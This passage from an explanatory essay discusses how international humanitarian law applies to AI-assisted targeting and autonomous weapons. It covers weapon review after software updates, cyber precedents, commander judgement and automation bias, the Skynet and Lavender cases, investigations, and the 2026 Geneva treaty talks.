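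Afina proposes using auditing software to monitor the system constantly instead of reviewing it on a fixed timetable, because some systems change quickly and others hardly at all. If the system's performance fell too far or became too uncertain, it would go back for full testing and legal review. Her report on the consultations adds that states should record the assumptions behind each approval and the conditions that would require a new review. After an attack, they should check whether the system still performs as it did when lawyers reviewed it.

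Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and in Buchan's view an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. He therefore rejects continuous review, although Australia's official guide favours reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their lives. If a state modifies a program that defends its own networks so that it can also attack the enemy's, it must review the program again, but it need not review a drone again after making it lighter to save fuel. A change in the state's legal obligations also requires a new review.

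Afina's and Buchan's positions are fairly close in practice. Afina's constant audits are mostly monitoring, with a full review only when a problem turns up. Buchan's rule also needs monitoring, because states can't respond to a material change they haven't noticed, but he does not say that Article 36 requires them to look for one. Afina's argument from precautions helps here, since a commander can hardly take feasible care while ignoring signs that a program has deteriorated.

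Boulanin told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that some people would consider a weapon that keeps learning in the field inherently unlawful, because it would need a new review to verify how the learning had changed it. He expected armed forces to collect the data during a mission, then retest the system before using it again. Reviewers would then have a fixed version to examine.

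Afina wants lawyers and developers to build in other safeguards before deployment. The commander's screen would show a confidence score for each identification, and a fail-safe would take effect if the score fell below a set percentage. This should catch some doubtful cases, but the program can also give a high score to a wrong identification, especially in a place unlike the one where its developers trained it. Testers would therefore have to check that suggestions marked 90% are correct about nine times in ten.

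Afina's comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, made to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, also supports reviewing a system more than once, because people could notice side effects after release and withdraw a product that was going wrong. An army could first run a targeting program alongside its analysts without acting on the results. The comparison is weaker on independence, because the drug regulator is separate from the companies it regulates, whereas a defence ministry may review a system it wants to use, and usually does so in secret. Afina acknowledged that secrecy would make independent audits difficult.

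### An update after approval

Suppose an army buys a program that suggests possible arms depots from drone images. The army's state is a party to Additional Protocol I. The reviewers approve the program for rural areas, on condition that two analysts check every suggestion and that the program hides any suggestion with confidence below 90%.

Testers try the program on 10,000 civilian buildings, of which 9,000 are homes and warehouses and 1,000 are clinics and schools. It wrongly flags 180 of the homes and warehouses and 10 of the clinics and schools. A year later, the supplier sends a retrained version. On the same test, it wrongly flags 90 homes and warehouses but 60 clinics and schools.

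Total errors have fallen from 190 to 150, so an audit that tracked only the total would show an improvement. But the program is now six times as likely to flag a clinic or school, and the fail-safe will not help if its confidence about those buildings is above 90%. The kind of monitoring Afina proposes would detect the problem only if someone had set a separate limit for errors involving specially protected buildings.

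Under Buchan's test, the army has to decide whether the retraining was a material change. The retraining should count as one, even though the program still does the same job, because the test results behind the approval no longer describe the program. British policy, which Buchan cites, requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The army should go back to the old version until the new one has been reviewed. The reviewers might approve the new version if analysts also check each suggestion against a list of known clinics and schools.

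The army could also cause problems without updating the software, by using the old version in a city. The approval covered only rural areas, and the analysts might have far more suggestions to check there. The reviewers' record of their assumptions would show that the new use needs another review.

### Cyber operations

Lawyers had already faced the problem of reviewing software in cyber operations. The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which international experts set out how existing law applies to cyberspace. Under Rule 110, every state must ensure that the cyber means of warfare it acquires or uses comply with the law that binds it, but only parties to Additional Protocol I must carry out the full Article 36 review. Buchan notes that most of the experts thought advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. He doubts that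 this would work for complex AI, because a commander and a lawyer in the field may lack the technical knowledge.

According to CCDCOE, the experts also thought that cyber tools would rarely be unlawful by nature, since a tool passes that test if someone can use it lawfully. Most of the reviewers' work is therefore setting conditions of use, as it is with targeting software.

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* says that department policy requires legal review of weapons that use cyber capabilities, but that not every cyber capability is a weapon. Australia similarly says that a cyber capability could require an Article 36 review "in certain circumstances". CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* gives a common definition of a weapon as the part of a system that causes damage, injury or death. Code that destroys a power station's controls would meet this definition, but a program that only maps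 the station's network before the attack would not. Afina found much the same gap in the review of targeting software.

Participants in the UNIDIR consultations discussed the Tallinn Manual and the Montreux Document of 2008 as possible models for a text on autonomous weapons. In the Montreux Document, states set out existing obligations and good practices concerning private military and security companies. Both texts clarify existing law without creating a treaty. This was useful because the participants disagreed about whether a treaty was needed, and Afina wanted a way to explain current law without prejudging that question.

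Twenty scholars and practitioners, directed by Michael Schmitt, spent three years writing the first *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, which contains 95 rules and a commentary recording their disagreements. Experts can go into that much detail because they do not have to commit their governments. The Montreux Document has the support of states, but it does not bind them either. Afina did not choose between the two models, and described a tension between a general text that many states would support and a detailed one that fewer would. She also found that states were more comfortable discussing practical measures than trying to agree on interpretation, which favours something like the Montreux Document, at least to begin with.

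There is little public evidence that Afina has been involved in initiatives on cyber law. UNIDIR lists cyber among her past research interests but names no such initiative. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) covers a session she moderated in June 2025 for RAISE, a roundtable that UNIDIR runs with Microsoft. RAISE aims to encourage compliance with international law, but its subject is AI in security and defence.

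## Using a system in an attack: human judgement, error and investigation

After reviewers have approved a system and set conditions for its use, a commander still has to decide whether to use it in a particular attack. Afina's fullest account of that decision comes from consultations that UNIDIR held between November 2024 and March 2025. Government experts and some scholars met for two or three days at a time in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore to discuss how IHL applies to LAWS. UNIDIR also spoke to some governments separately.

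The regional meetings were closed and in person, under the Chatham House rule. Participants worked through scenarios involving autonomous weapons, exchanged views on the law and considered what kind of document might clarify it. Afina does not name the governments that held each view and mostly uses phrases such as "many participants" instead of numbers. Her report is good evidence of the range of official opinion, but not of how many governments hold each view.

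### Before, during and after an attack

Afina's report places legal review before an attack, and places planning and the rules on precautions, proportionality and distinction during it. After an attack, states must assess the damage and investigate suspected violations. Afina notes that participants did not necessarily endorse this division.

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Many participants thought that with an autonomous weapon this definition covers activation, launch and navigation as well as the strike. On this reading, if a commander launches a drone that searches an area for three hours before it hits a vehicle, the attack lasts for three hours and the commander must be ready to cancel it throughout. On a narrower reading, the attack begins only when the drone strikes, when it may be too late to stop it.

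Participants in several regions also found that the phases overlap. If a program keeps learning in the field, checking its performance after one attack also serves as a check before the next.

### What the commander must judge

Participants expected AI to help assess proportionality by collecting live information about a target and its surroundings. But many states and experts thought a human commander should make the final assessment. They also stressed local knowledge. For example, a program that counts only the people on a bridge would miss the harm that destroying it would do to civilians who have no other way across.

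The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues more broadly, in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, that relying too much on computational models to support these decisions could displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Dorsey treats proportionality as a last safeguard, for cases where an attacker has taken all feasible precautions and still expects to harm civilians. If a program rates ten expected deaths as acceptable, for instance, staff may not ask whether they could avoid those deaths by attacking an hour later.

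In her thesis, Afina is more willing than Dorsey to let software help weigh military advantage against harm. She wants developers to make the software explain how it calculated the advantage and the "excessiveness" of the harm, and to train it on clear legal indicators of what is excessive. Dorsey's position is more convincing, because the law has no such indicators. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but no amount of data will show how many deaths a command post is worth. Developers who choose a figure make part of the commander's decision years in advance. Afina would keep human oversight of these decisions, so she and Dorsey might agree on many actual systems.

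Participants also suggested that, before using an autonomous weapon, commanders ask why the operation needs autonomy and whether another weapon, non-lethal force or a different time would work as well. Commanders could also consider how valuable the target is, since a minor one may not justify the risk. Article 57 already requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. The more detailed questions are proposals for good practice, and Afina does not present them as an agreed reading of the law.

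An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. To make this possible, participants proposed monitoring the area and the weapon continuously, limiting where and how long the weapon can operate, and giving the commander a way to stop it. The limits matter most where the enemy can jam communications, because the commander may be unable to send a stop order. Boulanin had suggested a similar limit in evidence to the UK Parliament, saying that a weapon could loiter for ten minutes rather than three hours.

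The consultations left some large gaps. Participants asked how well a commander must understand the system but did not settle the question. They also disagreed about what constant care means in practice. They hardly discussed the defender's duties under Article 58, such as the duty to avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas.

### Probabilities and the Skynet figures

Afina devotes the last main chapter of her thesis to uncertainty. She says people should not treat a machine-learning program's output as infallible, because it is an estimate. Even a sound estimate may not settle the legal question. A program may report 80% confidence that a building is a military objective, but the building might be a command centre by day and a civilian shelter at night.

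She uses figures from leaked documents about Skynet, the National Security Agency programme that picked out the Al Jazeera journalist. When set to miss half the couriers they were looking for, its algorithms wrongly flagged 0.18% of people who were not couriers, or about 18 in every 10,000.

Suppose that Skynet searched the same population as in the earlier courier example, one million people including 100 couriers. The program finds 50 of the couriers. It also flags 0.18% of the other 999,900 people, or about 1,800. Fewer than 3% of the roughly 1,850 people flagged are couriers.

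Afina adds that the figures came from controlled tests, so the program might do worse in the field. She would expect a human commander to validate the result when there is plenty of time and the decision is whether to kill someone. Even if analysts validating the result cleared 95% of the innocent people and confirmed every courier, the final list would still contain 90 innocent people and 50 couriers.

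A flag from a program like this is therefore, at most, a reason to start investigating someone. Analysts would need evidence from other sources, because rechecking the same phone records could easily repeat the program's mistake. They would also have to establish that the person was a lawful target, which does not follow simply from carrying messages for an armed group.

### Automation bias and human control

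People who check a machine's output often trust it too much, favouring its suggestion over looking for information themselves. This is called automation bias. In Afina's example, a commander treats a system's recommendations as certain although the system is known to reach at most 80% certainty. She concludes that human control may be needed to comply with the law but does not guarantee compliance. A person can approve a machine's mistake, or deliberately use an accurate machine to attack civilians.

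Doubt can prevent a mistaken attack. During the Falklands war in 1982, the British admiral Sandy Woodward had permission to shoot down an aircraft that his force suspected was Argentine. He asked for another check and called off the attack 20 seconds before launch, after learning that the aircraft was a Brazilian airliner. Afina acknowledges that uncertainty could also have pushed him to fire. Still, the story suggests that a screen should show any doubt about a target's identity, because a commander who sees only the word "hostile" has less reason to ask for another check.

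Afina told the UK Parliament that human involvement might be necessary in areas with many civilians, but that in very fast operations human limitations could make compliance less likely. She described one company's solution, a pop-up that freezes all decision-making until an operator confirms that the target is lawful. The operator has to answer, but can still click "yes" without checking. One analyst could get through the 1,850 people in the Skynet example in just over ten hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about a working year at an hour each.

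Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers spent about twenty seconds on each person Lavender suggested as a target, in many cases only confirming that the person was male. Human Rights Watch argues that human control is meaningful only if people can mentally keep up with the speed and number of decisions. It wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt this limit and other safeguards.

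Afina and Human Rights Watch both think that what counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances, including the time available. Human Rights Watch adds that armed forces cannot choose a faster method and then use the resulting time pressure as an excuse for checking less. This addition is important because an army that generates thousands of names has chosen to work at that pace, unlike a ship's crew that has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

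They differ more over the moratorium. Afina thinks an overall ban on military AI is neither productive nor realistic, although she accepts that some opaque systems may be too risky to deploy. The reports about Lavender are a strong reason to stop using software in the way they describe, but a weaker reason to stop using a program whose suggestions analysts have weeks to investigate.

### How much error the law allows

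IHL does not require certainty before an attack, and states disagree about how much doubt requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian. Britain and France say the presumption of civilian status applies only when there is "substantial doubt". The US *Law of War Manual* calls for a good-faith assessment based on the information available.

Afina declines to set a minimum confidence level for software. She suggests that 80% might be less controversial for a person in a trench than for someone in a crowded city, and that any threshold should only guide the commander. She is right not to treat a threshold as permission to attack. If an 80% score is well calibrated, one in five people who receive it are not lawful targets, so the commander needs other evidence even when the person is in a trench.

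Afina uses the Rendulic rule to explain why the law may excuse some mistakes. Lothar Rendulic was a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge over this destruction, judging his actions by the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. Afina warns that commanders may stretch claims of military necessity to excuse too much.

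The rule's purpose is also narrower than Afina needs, because it helps to decide whether a person is guilty of a crime but not necessarily whether the state broke the law. And an honest belief does not show that the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who knew that fewer than 3% of Skynet's flags were correct could not reasonably rely on one, but a commander who had heard only about the 0.18% false alarm rate might honestly do so. In that case, much of the fault would lie with whoever decided what to tell the commander.

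Mistakes can also happen after someone has correctly identified a place as protected. On 3 October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, reportedly killing more than 30 people. The hospital was on the US list of places not to attack, but the aircrew could not access it. They sent the coordinates to their base before firing, and nobody there checked them. Afina uses the case to show that accuracy depends on communications and procedures as well as the weapon.

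She also says that errors like this are one reason people want AI in targeting. Software could have helped at Kunduz by comparing the coordinates with the list and warning the crew, but that is a simple database search, which doesn't need machine learning. The case is a better argument for automating routine checks than for letting a program identify targets.

### Investigating suspected violations

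States have to suppress violations of IHL and prosecute the most serious ones, so they must be able to investigate. There is no agreed procedure for investigating. Afina draws on guidelines by Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons, which say that an effective investigation should make it possible to determine whether there was a violation, identify individual and systemic causes, and prepare the way for any remedy.

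Opaque models make this harder. In 1991 the researcher Dean Pomerleau was testing a self-driving military vehicle when it suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge. He could not tell why from its neural network. After extensive tests, he found that it had been using the grass beside the road as a guide, which failed at the bridge. He could find this out because he still had the program and could keep testing it. Investigators of an air strike may find that the supplier has updated the program and that nobody kept the sensor data.

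Participants in the consultations raised concerns about missing forensic evidence. They also pointed out that investigators may struggle to establish whether anyone used an autonomous weapon, or to attribute an attack they have no way to trace.

The missing explanation matters legally because an attacker has to justify the choice of target. On the Red Cross's interpretation, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if they do something that is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against another. A label of "hostile" from a program does not show that any of these conditions was met.

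Afina suggests designing the screen to show the main factors behind each result, such as a weapon or an armed group's symbol, and keeping video of the scene. The video is probably more valuable because, as she notes, critics have found that explanations produced afterwards may not match what the model computed. With video, investigators could at least see whether the man was carrying a rifle or a spade.

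Her report on the consultations adds practical measures. States could record how they developed the system and who authorised its use, and investigators could examine what information the commander had and what data went into the weapon. If a violation is suspected, the system could be suspended until the investigation ends. To rerun the program, investigators would also need its exact version, settings and original input. A log of how long the operator spent on each check would help reveal automation bias.

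With these records, investigators could judge many of the commander's decisions without fully understanding the model. Finding out why the model failed would still require testing like Pomerleau's. Afina thinks that states arguably have a legal duty to find ways round the problem, and that opacity should not automatically excuse a commander. Ovink asked the UK Parliament how accountable people can be for deviations that they could not reasonably be expected to understand.

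### Whether new law is needed

Afina found general agreement in the consultations that IHL is an important framework for autonomous weapons and that their legality depends on their features and where armed forces use them. Even supporters of a new treaty were willing to work on practical measures, as long as this did not weaken the case for the treaty.

They disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Some argued that weapons operating without human oversight raise new problems of accountability, which a treaty could solve. Others replied that somebody always decides to deploy the weapon and can answer for that decision. They also disagreed about how much weight to give human rights law. Some of these disagreements were between agencies of the same government, so a country's position at the UN may not reflect the views of all its officials.

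Afina told the UK Parliament in 2023 that a treaty would be incredibly difficult to agree in the geopolitical climate of the time. She favoured clarifying the law through a mixture of binding and non-binding texts. Agreeing a treaty has so far proved as difficult as she expected.

In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' statement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* showed wide support, but all 128 parties had to agree. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

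After an all-night session, the conference adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. Experts will continue drafting the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞.

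For now, commanders who use autonomous weapons must rely on existing law, as Afina assumed they would. Even a binding agreement from the Geneva talks might not cover programs like Lavender, because those talks concern autonomous weapons. States discussed the wider military uses of AI separately, in the UN exchanges of June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its call for a moratorium.
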